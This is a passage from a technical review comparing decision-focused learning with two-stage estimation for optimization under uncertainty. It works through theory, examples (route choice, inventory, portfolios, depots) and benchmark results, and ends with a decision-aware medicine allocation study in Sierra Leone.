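Elmachtoub and Grigas state that their consistency result requires a well-specified model, but decision-focused learning should help most when the model is misspecified. SPO+ does work in one kind of misspecified problem. If some linear model makes the single best decision on every training example of a linear program, multiplying its predictions by a large enough number brings its SPO+ loss to zero. Any model with zero SPO+ loss also has zero regret, so minimizing SPO+ finds a model with no training regret whenever a linear model can achieve this with no ties. This is why the best SPO+ lines also make no wrong choices in the earlier two-edge example from Elmachtoub and Grigas, where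 the costs are curved.

The guarantee no longer holds when every model in the class must make some mistakes. Suppose route 1 always costs about 2, and route 2 costs about 1 on dry days (60 percent of days) and about 6 on wet days, with small normal noise in both costs. Given the weather, the costs satisfy every condition for consistency. But a model that cannot use the weather and must make the same prediction every day faces the skewed distribution from before. The minimizer of SPO+ again chooses route 2, with an average regret of about 1.6. Minimizing squared error predicts the mean costs, (2, 3), and so chooses route 1, with an average regret of about 0.6. Misspecification can therefore make the cost distribution skewed even when the noise is symmetric, and a convex surrogate can then do worse than fitting the costs.

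There is a computational reason to expect such failures. Elmachtoub and Grigas showed that minimizing regret over a training set is at least as hard as minimizing classification errors, which is NP-hard in many cases, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. But minimizing SPO+ over linear models is computationally easy. Gupta and Huang point out that if minimizing a convex loss always led to the best model in a misspecified class, it would also solve the NP-hard problem, so it cannot be expected to find that model without further assumptions on the data.

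Gupta and Huang's perturbation-gradient losses make the opposite trade-off. In the weather example, ignoring the noise, their backward loss with a shift of h = 0.1 is 2 at the prediction (2, 3). It is at least 3 for every prediction that favours route 2, because it is never below the true cost, so minimizing it leads to route 1. For polyhedra, Gupta and Huang prove that the excess regret over the best model in the class shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2), with a factor that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of corners. For general feasible sets and linear models, the rate is roughly (d·p/n)^(1/4). Like the convergence result described earlier, both rates assume smoothly spread predictions and exact minimization of the loss. In their misspecified simulation, which used gradient methods and 100 trials, the excess regret approached zero for the perturbation-gradient losses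 but not for squared error, SPO+, Fenchel–Young or black-box differentiation.

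## When two-stage estimation is provably better, and when it is worse

Suppose route A always costs 1.5 and route B costs x² on average, where the feature x takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Route B is the better choice when x is 0 or 1. The table shows two straight lines that an analyst might use to predict B's cost.

| x | Mean cost of route B | Least-squares line, −1 + 3x | Alternative line, −1 + 2x |
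|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Mean squared error | | 1 | 4.5 |
| Mean regret | | 0.125 | 0 |

The least-squares line leads to the wrong route at x = 1, where it predicts 2 and the driver takes route A at a cost of 1.5 instead of 1. The alternative line fits much worse but always leads to the right route. More data will not fix the two-stage estimate, because the fitted line converges to −1 + 3x and the regret to 0.125. If x² is added as a feature, least squares recovers the true costs, and accuracy no longer conflicts with low regret.

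If the model class contains the true model, both two-stage and decision-focused training reach zero regret with enough data. According to most of the theory, two-stage training gets there faster.

### Three estimators for smooth decisions

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of turning n past observations into a decision. Estimate-then-optimize is two-stage training with a full probability model. It fits a family of distributions by maximum likelihood, then makes the best decision under the fitted distribution. Integrated estimation-optimization uses the same family but picks the distribution whose best decision has the lowest average loss on the past data. Sample average approximation uses no model and directly picks the decision with the lowest average loss on that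 data. The analysis assumes that the best decision changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so it covers order quantities and portfolio weights but not choices between routes, where the best decision can jump from one route to another.

If the family contains the true distribution, all three regrets shrink like 1/n. In large samples, estimate-then-optimize has the lowest regret, followed by integrated estimation and then sample averaging. The ordering holds in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, which means the better method's regret is no more likely to exceed any given threshold. So the better method has lower average regret and no greater risk of very large regret.

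One of their test problems shows where the differences come from. A seller stocks five products, numbered j = 1 to 5, with normally distributed demands that have mean 3j and standard deviation 1. Each unit left over costs 1 and each unit short costs 5, so the best order is 0.967 above the mean. The model has the right standard deviations and assumes means of j·θ, which leaves only θ to estimate. The usual large-sample formulas give these expected regrets:

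```
estimate-then-optimize:         0.75 / n
integrated estimation:          1.67 / n
sample average approximation:   8.34 / n
```

Near the best decision, regret is proportional to the square of the error, so the method whose estimates vary least does best. The Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on the precision of estimators, implies that maximum likelihood has the lowest large-sample variance when the model is correct. Integrated estimation also estimates θ, but the slope of the stocking cost depends only on whether demand was above or below the order, not by how much, and losing that information makes the variance 2.2 times as large. Sample averaging also doesn't use the link between the products and estimates five separate orders, which makes the regret another five times as large.

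Integrated estimation has no advantage over sample averaging when each decision corresponds to exactly one parameter value. For example, in the newsvendor problem with exponential demand, choosing θ by past profit is the same as choosing the order quantity by past profit.

### Why misspecification reverses the order

If the family does not contain the true distribution, estimate-then-optimize converges to the member that fits the data best. Integrated estimation converges to the member that leads to the best decision, so its regret in the limit can't be higher. Sample averaging isn't restricted to a family and converges to the best decision overall. Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore obtain the opposite ranking from the case where the family contains the true distribution, with sample averaging first and estimate-then-optimize last, and the differences no longer shrink as data accumulate.

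In one misspecified version of the five-product problem, the seller assumes standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 although all are 1. With unlimited data, a seller using estimate-then-optimize estimates θ correctly but orders far too much of most products. The resulting regret is about 7.6, which roughly doubles the lowest possible expected cost of 7.5. Integrated estimation, the decision-focused method, lowers θ to compensate, but one parameter cannot correct five orders, and regret is still about 6.8. The seller would do much better to drop the model.

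Elmachtoub and colleagues also moved the assumed standard deviations gradually from right to wrong and found that the ranking reversed gradually. By the same large-sample formulas, if the seller's model is slightly wrong, with assumed standard deviations of 1.2, 1.15, 1.1, 1.05 and 1, each regret is roughly a fixed part from the wrong model plus a part that shrinks like 1/n.

| Method | Correct model, n = 100 | Slightly wrong, n = 20 | Slightly wrong, n = 100 | Slightly wrong, n = 1,000 |
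|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate-then-optimize | 0.007 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| Integrated estimation | 0.017 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| Sample average approximation | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.008 |

With the slightly wrong model, two-stage estimation is best up to about 70 observations, integrated estimation from there to about 170, and sample averaging beyond that. Halving the errors in the standard deviations would quadruple both thresholds. Misspecification therefore favours decision-focused training only when it causes more error than limited data does. Nearly every model is somewhat wrong, so knowing this about a model isn't enough to choose a method.

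The theorems extend to problems with known constraints and to decisions that depend on features. With features, unrestricted sample averaging is useless because it can memorize the best decision for every past case without determining what to do in new ones. Elmachtoub and colleagues caution that, with small samples, a correct model may need so many parameters that a smaller, incorrect one gives better decisions.

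### Fast rates for linear costs

Route choices change in jumps, so they need a different analysis. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) begins with a decision z between −1 and 1 that has cost Y·z. The feature x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and given x, Y has mean x and noise variance σ². The best decision is −1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative. The model predicts the mean of Y as x − θ, so its decision switches at x = θ. The true θ is 0, and using a different θ gives an average regret of θ²/2.

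The two-stage method uses least squares to estimate θ as the average of x − Y. This estimate has variance σ²/n, so the method's expected regret is σ²/(2n). Integrated training picks the threshold with the lowest total cost on the past data. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 observations, the two-stage regret shrank like n^(−1.02) and the integrated regret like n^(−0.67). At these rates, halving the regret takes about twice as much data for the two-stage method and nearly three times as much for the integrated one.

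Two-stage estimation can do better because regret discards information. Consider an observation with x = 0.9 and Y = 0.7. Under least squares, it suggests that θ is about 0.2 and counts as much as any other observation. Under integrated training, it shows only that the threshold should lie below 0.9, which most of the other data already show. Only observations close to the threshold help place it, and Y is almost pure noise there.

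A rough calculation gives the slower rate. About n·t/2 observations have x between 0 and t, and their average Y is t/2. Their total cost is about n·t²/4, with noise of about σ·√(n·t/2). The data can rule out a threshold of t only when the total exceeds the noise, which requires t to be at least on the order of n^(−1/3). At the smallest such t, the regret t²/2 is on the order of n^(−2/3).

The general result depends on how often two decisions nearly tie. Let Δ(x) be the difference in mean cost between the best corner of the feasible set and the next best. Hu and colleagues assume that

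```
probability that 0 < Δ(x) ≤ δ   is at most   (constant · δ)^α     for every δ > 0
```

A larger α means fewer near ties. The condition always holds for α = 0, and it holds for α = 1 when the features have a bounded density and the mean costs are linear in them. If the gap never falls below some fixed size, α can be as large as one likes. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds on regret are:

| α | Integrated training, n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) | Two-stage training, n^(−(1+α)/2) |
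|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1) |
| 2 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/2) |
| Very large | close to n^(−1) | faster than any fixed power of n |

Two-stage prediction errors are about n^(−1/2), so they change the decision only when the gap is about that small. Such cases make up a share of about n^(−α/2), and the regret in each is about n^(−1/2). Multiplying the share by the regret gives the two-stage rate in the table. For α = 1, this is the same argument used earlier to show that regret grows like the square of prediction error.

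Hu and colleagues also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm that assumes only that the best policy lies in a given class can beat the integrated rate in every problem. The gap between the columns therefore comes from the information each method uses, and a better solver would not close it. Two-stage training also makes the stronger assumption that the mean costs lie in the model class. The two-stage theorem also requires that a model with a small average error has a small error at nearly every x, which generally holds for linear models and trees.

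### When the mean is enough

These results rely on the property of linear costs described earlier, that the mean cost vector is enough to find the best decision. With a nonlinear objective, even an exact forecast of the mean can lead to a bad decision. In a portfolio objective given by Liu, the investor minimizes the average of

```
−ρ·(c·w) + (δ/2)·(c·w − w₀)²
```

where c holds the returns and w the shares of the money in each asset. The investor also chooses w₀, whose best value is the expected return, so the second term penalizes variance. Let asset A return 25 or −15 percent with equal probability, let asset B always return 4 percent, and set ρ = 1 and δ = 0.1. The best portfolio has 2.5 percent in A and a score of −4.01, where lower is better. If the solver receives only the mean returns, 5 and 4, it sets w₀ to the predicted return. The risk penalty is then zero, all the money goes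 into A, and the true score is 15.

Decision-focused training can improve on this by wrongly predicting that B returns more than A. All the money then goes into B, for a score of −4. Decision-focused training still cannot reach the optimum, because under any point forecast the solver puts everything into the asset with the higher predicted return, unless the forecasts tie. Two-stage estimation finds the best portfolio if it estimates the variance as well as the mean. A nonlinear objective is therefore a reason to estimate more than the mean, which two-stage methods can do. But Hu and colleagues point out that learning a full conditional distribution is a high-dimensional problem, and that training the policy directly may be more practical in such cases.

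### Correlated prediction targets

An objective can be linear in the decision but nonlinear in the predicted quantities. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) studied objectives whose coefficients combine two predictions, such as travel time multiplied by demand. It assumed unlimited data and perfect predictions of each mean, which ruled out misspecification and sampling error.

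Suppose a company must choose between two depots. Half the days are rainy. Customers order 20 parcels on rainy days and 10 on dry days. Travel from depot 1 takes 30 minutes on rainy days and 10 on dry days, while travel from depot 2 always takes 22 minutes.

| | Mean time × mean parcels | Mean of time × parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Depot 1 | 20 × 15 = 300 | (600 + 100)/2 = 350 |
| Depot 2 | 22 × 15 = 330 | 330 |

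Although both forecasts are exact, they lead the company to choose depot 1, the worse option. The error of 50 is the covariance of time and demand, since E[T·D] = E[T]·E[D] + Cov(T, D). Multiplying the means is correct if time and demand are independent given the features. Cameron and colleagues prove that forecasting the means is also optimal if the two quantities are combined linearly, for example as a sum. For any nonlinear combination, they can construct a problem in which forecasting the means is not optimal.

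For products, they show that the ratio of the two-stage cost to the decision-focused cost can grow without limit as the problem gets larger. In their construction, some options have zero cost because at least one factor in certain pairs is always zero. But both factors have positive means, so the two-stage method predicts a positive cost for these options and avoids them in every part of the problem.

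They then simulated choosing one facility from 20 to serve 20 customers. Travel times to half of the facilities were correlated with demand through a hidden factor such as weather. The decision-focused network matched the best achievable choice at every level of correlation. The two-stage method did worse as the correlation became more positive, because it underestimated the demand-weighted travel time for the correlated facilities and tended to choose one of them. Negative correlation made its estimates just as wrong but seldom changed its choice, so the gap between the two methods hardly grew.

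The benchmark for the best achievable choice was a two-stage method that averaged the product of time and demand instead of averaging each one separately. The simulation therefore shows the harm of a badly chosen target more than any need to train through the optimizer. An analyst who knows which quantities will be multiplied can predict their product directly. Decision-focused training helps when the analyst doesn't know this, or when separate teams supply the forecasts. Cameron and colleagues found published systems for bus lines, ride sharing and supply chains that multiply separate forecasts in this way, but they found no public data to measure the loss.

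### The arguments on each side

Simple models are almost never exactly right. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing regret directly then leads to the best policy the model class allows, while two-stage training may not. They consider this perhaps the main reason to prefer decision-focused training, especially when a user needs a model simple enough to explain, such as a shallow decision tree.

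They reply that an analyst can often choose a richer model. In their shortest-path simulation, SPO+ beat least squares when both used the wrong linear model. With a flexible kernel model, least squares had lower regret than SPO+ and came close to the correctly specified case. But a flexible model needs more data. If the mean costs have about two derivatives and depend on five features, the two-stage bound for α = 1 weakens from n^(−1) to n^(−4/9), which is slower than the integrated rate for a correct parametric model. An organization with a few hundred records may not have enough data for a flexible model.

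Two-stage training also has a computational advantage. The best-in-class guarantee holds only for exact regret minimization, which is usually intractable. SPO+, the practical substitute, has been proven consistent only for well-specified models, where Hu and colleagues expect two-stage training to do better anyway. Under misspecification, SPO+ can do worse than squared error, as the earlier example with dry and wet days showed. Two-stage training can use any regression method, including those, such as gradient boosting, that do not minimize a loss over a fixed class.

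One defense of decision-focused training is that the fast rates for two-stage estimation are asymptotic and assume a correct model. In the five-product table, a slight error in the model canceled two-stage estimation's advantage at 100 observations. The perturbation-gradient losses described earlier also have guarantees under misspecification that SPO+ lacks.

### Mixing accuracy and regret

One compromise is to minimize a weighted sum:

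```
mean squared error + λ · mean regret
```

In the x² example, the least-squares line still minimizes the mixture until λ reaches 5/3. Beyond that, the best lines are close to −1.67 + 3.17x, with a mean squared error of about 1.21 and no regret. The mixture therefore avoids the bad decision with a much smaller error than the 4.5 of the line −1 + 2x. If the model class contains the true means, they minimize both parts of the sum in expectation, so the mixture introduces no lasting bias at any λ.

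The example also shows two weaknesses of the mixed loss. The best mixed line predicts a cost for route B just below 1.5 at x = 1, so a small error in the fit would reverse the decision. Gradient descent started from the least-squares line will never leave it, however large λ is, because the squared error and the regret both have zero gradient there. Replacing regret with a surrogate such as SPO+ addresses both problems but brings back the surrogate's bias.

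Directed regression makes the same compromise by blending coefficients instead of losses. As the data grow, the blend shifts towards the decision-focused coefficients, which agrees with the table for the slightly wrong model. An analyst can choose λ by comparing regret on held-out data, as Kao and colleagues did to choose their blend.

### What a practitioner can check

The first step is to work out what the objective requires the model to predict, because more data won't correct the wrong target. If costs are linear in the predicted quantities, the mean is enough. If the objective multiplies two forecasts, the analyst can compute the covariance of their errors on held-out data and, if it is large, predict the product directly. If risk, shortages or uncertain constraints matter, the first stage should estimate a quantile or a whole distribution.

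Patterns in a model's errors show that its model class is wrong. In the x² example, the errors of the least-squares line are 1, −1, −1 and 1, clearly showing curvature. If a flexible model predicts new cases much better than a simple one, the simple one is misspecified. Misspecification affects decisions only if the errors are large where two options nearly tie. An error of 1 at x = 3 does no harm, because route B costs 9 there and the options are far from tied.

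To judge whether the sample is large enough, the analyst can train both ways on growing subsets of the data and compare decision costs on the same held-out cases. If the two-stage costs level off above the decision-focused costs, model error has become the larger problem. If both are still falling, more data or a model with fewer parameters may help more than a new loss.

To judge how much decision-focused training could help, an analyst can compare the typical prediction error with the gap in predicted cost between the best and second-best decisions. If the gap is smaller than the error in only a few cases, two-stage training will make few mistakes, and decision-focused training can improve on it only slightly. If near ties are common, there is more room for improvement, but when costs are noisy, a regret-based loss also needs a great deal of data to locate the boundary between decisions.

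## Controlled comparisons on benchmark problems

The theory predicts that two-stage training does better when the model is right, and decision-focused training does better when the model is wrong and there are enough data. Elmachtoub and Grigas designed a simulation that can test this because one parameter, the degree, controls how wrong a linear model is. Several later benchmarks reuse their design.

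### Simulations with an adjustable error

The task is to cross a grid of 5 by 5 junctions from one corner to the opposite one at the lowest cost. Five features, drawn from a normal distribution, determine the costs of the 40 road segments:

```
cost of segment j = [ (u_j + 3)^degree + 1 ] · noise
```

Here u_j is the sum of the features that affect segment j, chosen by coin toss, divided by √5. Some runs have no noise, and the others multiply each cost by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. For a typical segment, u_j has a standard deviation of about 0.7. At degree 1, values of −0.7, 0 and 0.7 give average costs of 3.3, 4 and 4.7, so a linear model is correct. At degree 8, the same values give 784, 6,562 and 35,126, and no straight line comes close to all three. Least squares also gives great weight to the few segments with very high costs, which a good route mostly avoids.

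Elmachtoub and Grigas compared linear models trained with SPO+, squared error or absolute error loss against a random forest of 100 trees per segment. They trained on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 examples and ran 50 simulations per setting, drawing a new random rule linking features to costs for each simulation. They scored each method by its total regret on 10,000 new cases, divided by the total cost of the best routes.

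At degrees 1 and 2, the three linear models performed about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when there was noise. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally had the lowest regret. The random forest was almost always the worst with 100 or 1,000 examples, but it matched SPO+ with 5,000 examples and a high degree. Elmachtoub and Grigas say in their introduction that a linear SPO+ model dominates random forests even when the true relationship is highly nonlinear. Their results support this at 1,000 examples but not at 5,000.

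In their other simulation, the task is to choose a portfolio of 50 assets with a limit on its variance. The pattern was similar, but SPO+ needed a higher degree to pull ahead because the formula for returns stays closer to linear. At degree 4, typical low, middle and high average returns are 7.7, 10 and 12.7 percent, which is nearly a straight line. Even at degree 16 they are 5, 10 and 19 percent, so the linear model is much less wrong than it is for the road costs at degree 8.

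### Ten methods on seven problems

In their 2023 survey, Mandi and colleagues compared a two-stage baseline with ten decision-focused methods. Seven of these are SPO+, black-box differentiation, implicit maximum likelihood estimation, the Fenchel–Young loss, the contrastive loss with stored decisions, quadratic smoothing, and differentiation through an interior-point solver for linear programs. The other three are ranking losses, which compare stored decisions as a whole list (listwise), in pairs (pairwise), or by the difference in cost within each pair (pairwise-difference).

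They tuned every method on a grid of settings and kept the combination with the lowest regret on validation data. They tuned the two-stage baseline this way too, so even it took some account of decisions. Their listed grid has 8 combinations each for the baseline and SPO+, and 576 for implicit maximum likelihood estimation. More combinations give a method more chances to find a good setting, but also to look good on the validation data by luck.

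Each tuned method then ran ten times with different random seeds. On most of the problems, the seeds changed only the starting weights. The spread of results on those problems therefore shows how sensitive a method is to its starting weights, but not how much the ranking would change with new data.

| Problem | Data | Model | Did best | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, degree 1 | Synthetic | Linear | Two-stage, then SPO+ | The other nine |
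| Shortest path, degree 8 | Synthetic | Linear | Fenchel–Young | Two-stage, pairwise-difference |
| Portfolio | Synthetic | Linear | SPO+, contrastive, pairwise, pairwise-difference | Fenchel–Young, black-box, implicit maximum likelihood, quadratic smoothing |
| Warcraft maps | Game images | Convolutional network | Listwise, SPO+, contrastive | Two-stage |
| Scheduling | Irish electricity prices | Linear | SPO+, Fenchel–Young, implicit maximum likelihood, contrastive, pairwise-difference | Quadratic smoothing, interior-point, listwise, pairwise |
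| Knapsack | Irish electricity prices, synthetic weights | Linear | Black-box, quadratic smoothing | Fenchel–Young, ranking losses, and contrastive at larger capacities |
| Matching | Citation network | One hidden layer | Implicit maximum likelihood, quadratic smoothing | Two-stage and most others |

On the shortest-path problem, with 1,000 examples and noise, the results agree with those of Elmachtoub and Grigas. The two-stage baseline had the lowest regret at degree 1 and tied with SPO+ at degree 2. Implicit maximum likelihood estimation had the lowest regret at degree 4, closely followed by Fenchel–Young and SPO+. At degree 8, nine of the ten decision-focused methods beat the baseline.

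On the portfolio problem, by contrast, the baseline did very well, and SPO+ beat it at every degree except 1, but only slightly. Four methods had higher regret than the baseline. Mandi and colleagues suspect that these methods, which were designed for linear constraints, do not suit the quadratic limit on risk. The nearly linear returns also left little for any method to gain, except at degree 16, where the contrastive loss and all three ranking losses did better than SPO+.

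On the Warcraft maps, all eight decision-focused methods that could run beat the baseline by a wide margin, and the margin grew with map size. Mandi and colleagues explain that if the error per tile stays the same, a larger map has more places where an error can change the path. Quadratic smoothing and the interior-point method were too slow to run with the image network.

The scheduling and knapsack problems use the same price records, from November 2011 to the end of 2013, and the same kind of linear model with eight features, but methods that did well on one often did badly on the other. In the scheduling problem, 10 to 20 tasks must each run without interruption on one of three machines. Quadratic smoothing and the interior-point method let the solver split tasks during training, and the resulting schedule can be far from any valid one. In the knapsack problem, allowing fractions of items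 gives a solution close to the whole-number one, and quadratic smoothing had the lowest regret at the smallest capacity. How well a relaxation approximates the real problem seems to matter more here than the prediction task.

In the matching problem, every method had a relative regret above 80 percent, so even the best one obtained less than a fifth of the attainable value. Implicit maximum likelihood estimation clearly did best when the diversity rules were loose. Most other methods clearly beat the baseline only when the rules were strictest. Because every method did so poorly, these results are a weak basis for ranking them.

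The seventh problem, choosing the best fifth of a set of items, has no two-stage baseline because the training data contain only the correct choices, not the items' values. Most methods performed about equally well on it, and black-box differentiation did worst.

No method was best on every problem, but Mandi and colleagues single out SPO+ as the most consistent. Five of the ten methods (the contrastive loss, the ranking losses and the interior-point method) came from earlier work by members of this group. Several of these did badly on some problems, so there is little sign that the group favoured its own methods.

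### Stronger two-stage predictors

A linear model trained on squared error is easy to beat when the true relationship is nonlinear. In *PyEPO*, which introduces a software library for decision-focused training, Tang and Khalil (2022) also tested two-stage pipelines with better predictors. One used a random forest, and the other used Auto-Sklearn, which searched automatically for a good regression model for up to ten minutes. The decision-focused methods all used linear models. The problems were the 5-by-5 grid, a knapsack with 32 items and two capacities, and a tour of 20 cities with 190 unknown distances. Tang and Khalil generated ten new data sets for each setting.

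With 5,000 examples, the random forest had the lowest regret in many settings. Auto-Sklearn usually beat the random forest and linear regression, but did poorly at predicting the 190 distances of the tour problem. Linear models trained on SPO+ or Fenchel–Young were the best or close to the best in every setting. They needed less data than the random forest and beat Auto-Sklearn at high degrees.

Tang and Khalil conclude that two-stage training does worse than SPO+ even after careful model selection. The random forest's results at 5,000 examples don't fit that conclusion. However, the comparison restricts the decision-focused methods to linear models, so it doesn't show what SPO+ could do with a flexible one. In the kernel experiment described earlier, Hu and colleagues trained the same flexible model with each loss, and least squares had the lower regret.

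On 12-by-12 Warcraft maps, Tang and Khalil found that a two-stage network performed about as well as SPO+ and Fenchel–Young, and they suggest that the problem may not need decision-focused training. In a larger benchmark, Mandi and colleagues found a large gap between two-stage and decision-focused training on maps of the same size. Both experiments used the first five layers of ResNet18, but the training settings differed, and neither isolates the cause of the discrepancy. Part of the gap in the larger benchmark plausibly comes from how well the baseline was trained rather than from the loss.

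The results for black-box differentiation also conflict. It had the lowest regret on the two larger knapsack capacities in the Mandi benchmark, but it did so badly on the shortest-path problem in *PyEPO* that Tang and Khalil left it out of their plots of prediction error against regret. The two experiments used different data, but differences in tuning may also be part of the reason for the conflict. Mandi and colleagues tried four strengths of the shift with each of eight learning rates, while Tang and Khalil say their search was limited and may not have found the best settings.

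Tang and Khalil also measured how much decision-focused training reduces prediction accuracy. At degree 4 with noise, SPO+ and Fenchel–Young had higher prediction errors than the two-stage models, mainly because the predicted costs were on the wrong scale, which doesn't affect the route. Adding squared error to the loss reduced the prediction error to about that of linear regression and hardly changed the regret. At least in this simulation, a user who needs both believable forecasts and good routes can get most of both.

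*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) tests the role of misspecification in another setting, where the model chooses one of several options in each round and updates its parameters after seeing the costs. The experiment gradually changes the true relationship from linear to nonlinear. The paper hypothesized that decision-focused training would perform best once the model was badly wrong, but reports only that it becomes competitive.

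### Training time and larger problems

Two-stage training is much faster because it never calls the solver. On the scheduling problem, Mandi and colleagues found that one pass through the training data took almost 100 times as long with SPO+, black-box differentiation, implicit maximum likelihood estimation or Fenchel–Young as with two-stage training. The hardest schedules take about 0.1 seconds to solve, compared with 0.001 seconds for a knapsack. At 0.1 seconds per solve, one pass over 1,000 examples takes 100 seconds if each example is solved once, and training needs many passes for every combination of settings tested.

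The contrastive and ranking losses avoid most of this computation by reusing stored decisions, a method called solution caching. Mandi and colleagues recommend the contrastive loss for large problems because its regret was about as low as that of SPO+ on most of their tests. The results from Berden and colleagues in the earlier table weaken that advice, because the contrastive loss with stored decisions had much higher regret than squared error on the knapsack problem and did no better on the shortest path problem.

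Tang and Khalil also trained with relaxed solvers, which allow fractions of items, and found that this cut training time substantially and hardly affected regret on the knapsack problem. With little data, the relaxed versions sometimes did better, perhaps because the cruder solver prevented overfitting. On the tour problem, the result depended on how closely the relaxation approximated the original problem. Running solvers in parallel on more than four processor cores slowed training on the shortest-path problem, because starting the extra processes took longer than the solving time they saved.

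Methods designed for speed are not always faster. Cone-aligned vector estimation, which Tang and Khalil proposed in 2024, replaces the solver with a smaller quadratic program that measures how far the predicted costs are from the normal cone of the best decision. Berden and colleagues found it faster than SPO+ on the shortest path problem (3.4 seconds against 18.6) and the knapsack problem (173.5 against 303.3), but slower on random linear programs (469.1 against 180.2). These times come from one laptop-class processor. The method's regret on the knapsack problem was 11.1 percent, slightly worse than that of squared error.

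Most benchmark problems are small, with between 25 and a few hundred unknown costs. When Berden and colleagues enlarged the knapsack problem, the training time of SPO+ and Fenchel–Young rose steeply, especially as they added capacity limits. The solver-free LAVA loss stayed fast and gave similar regret. In *Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition*, Eilles-Chan Way, Percot and colleagues (2026) split a large problem into smaller, easier ones and use Lagrange multipliers to push the separate solutions to agree. They report that this consistently beat standard decision-focused training on instances with up to eight times as many variables as usual. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* reports that a loss using multipliers from occasional solves gave competitive decisions with much shorter training times. Each of these last two results comes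 from the group that proposed the method.

### How far the results carry over

In the benchmarks, decision-focused training helps when a linear model is fit to a strongly nonlinear relationship, but much of this evidence comes from repeating one experiment. Elmachtoub and Grigas, Tang and Khalil, Mandi and colleagues, and Berden and colleagues all generate costs from essentially the same polynomial. The large benchmark, the solver-free study and the decomposition study also share an author, Tias Guns. The comparisons in *PyEPO* are the closest to an independent check, and they show the same pattern on the polynomial data but different results on the game maps.

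Mandi and colleagues deliberately used weak models. They note that a network with several layers could predict the shortest-path costs more accurately, and that they chose a linear model to see how the methods perform when predictions are inaccurate. This is a fair test of the losses, but it provides little evidence of how much an organization free to choose its model would gain.

The gain shrinks on more realistic data. In experiments by Berden and colleagues, replacing squared error with SPO+ cut regret by 89 percent on random linear programs with degree-8 costs and by 64 percent on the shortest path problem. It cut regret by only 20 percent on a knapsack problem whose item values were real California house prices, which the model predicted from eight features such as location. The model was linear here too, so a better predictor might have made the gain even smaller. One data set isn't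 enough to show how large the gain usually is, but the polynomial simulations probably overstate it.

Regret percentages from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Each measures regret against a planner given the costs in advance. Mandi and colleagues multiplied the shortest-path costs by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so even a model that predicted the average costs exactly would have some regret. Berden and colleagues added no noise, so all the regret in their version is avoidable. The noise in these simulations is also symmetric about the average cost for given features, so none of them includes the occasional severe delays that can lead SPO+ to choose the wrong route.

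Training data in the benchmarks usually include the true cost of every option, which both SPO+ and squared error require. A real delivery company has cost data mostly for the roads its drivers took.

A paper that proposes a new loss is also easier to publish if the loss improves results, so cases without a gain are probably underreported. The survey by Mandi and colleagues describes one such case, a 2021 study of last-mile delivery by Mandi, Canoy, Bucarey and Guns. The model learned which road planners prefer to take next from each stop, and a solver then found the most preferred set of routes for a fleet with limited capacity. Decision-focused training showed no advantage over two-stage training, which the researchers attributed to having fewer than 200 training instances. That fits the theory, in which two-stage estimation does better when data are scarce, but a well-specified model or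 a problem with few near ties would produce the same result.

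## Field deployments in health and inventory

Health agencies record how many patients received a medicine but not how many left without it, so their data are less complete than most benchmark data. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, a study in Sierra Leone, where public facilities give free medicine to pregnant women and young children. The National Medical Supplies Agency distributes the stock quarterly. Before 2023 it used a spreadsheet that forecast demand as the average of the previous three months, and district pharmacists often changed the results by hand. Officials estimated that about 42 percent of requests went unfilled, although some facilities received more than they could use.

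### Allocating medicines in Sierra Leone

The new system forecasts demand for each product at each facility, then solves a linear program that divides the stock to minimize expected unmet demand. No facility had more than 37 monthly records for a product, so the system trains a random forest on data from all facilities and many products together. Because poorer areas have more missing records, the training data also includes artificial examples in which demand is proportional to the local population, whose size is estimated from census and satellite data.

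The decision-focused step changes the weight of each training example. Suppose three clinics with no stock share 30 packs. Each is forecast to need 10 and receives 10, but the true demands are 15, 8 and 7. Raising the first clinic's forecast by 1 would move two thirds of a pack to it from the other two and reduce unmet demand by the same amount. Raising either of the other forecasts by 1 would take a third of a pack from the first clinic and increase unmet demand by that amount. An error in the first forecast therefore matters twice as much as an error in either of the others.

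Chung and colleagues derive these sensitivities from the KKT conditions of the allocation problem. In practice, they train the forest on squared error, compute the allocations it leads to, and train it again with new weights:

```
weight = 1 + c   if the allocation plus existing stock falls short of demand
weight = c       otherwise
```

The rule only approximates the derivation. If a share s of the clinics runs short, the sensitivities are 1 − s for those clinics and s for the rest, so the clinics that run short matter more only when they are a minority, whereas the rule always gives them more weight. But the rule works with any model that accepts weighted examples, and training needs no gradient through the solver. In Donti and colleagues' electricity experiment, similar reweighting produced most of the gain.

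### The estimate of 19 percent

The government used a randomized schedule to select 5 of the country's 16 districts, where the agency used the system from June to August 2023. The government had already fixed the total supply and the amounts for the 11 control districts, and the treated districts shared the remainder. The treated districts therefore could not gain by taking stock from the others, but the estimate would include the effect of any change in the total they received.

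Chung and colleagues measured consumption because unmet demand cannot be observed directly. If 100 patients need a medicine and 60 receive it, 40 go without, so raising consumption by 10 lowers unmet demand by 10. This holds as long as facilities do not hand out medicine that nobody needs. They found no sign of unneeded dispensing in the monthly records, though such aggregated data allow only a weak test.

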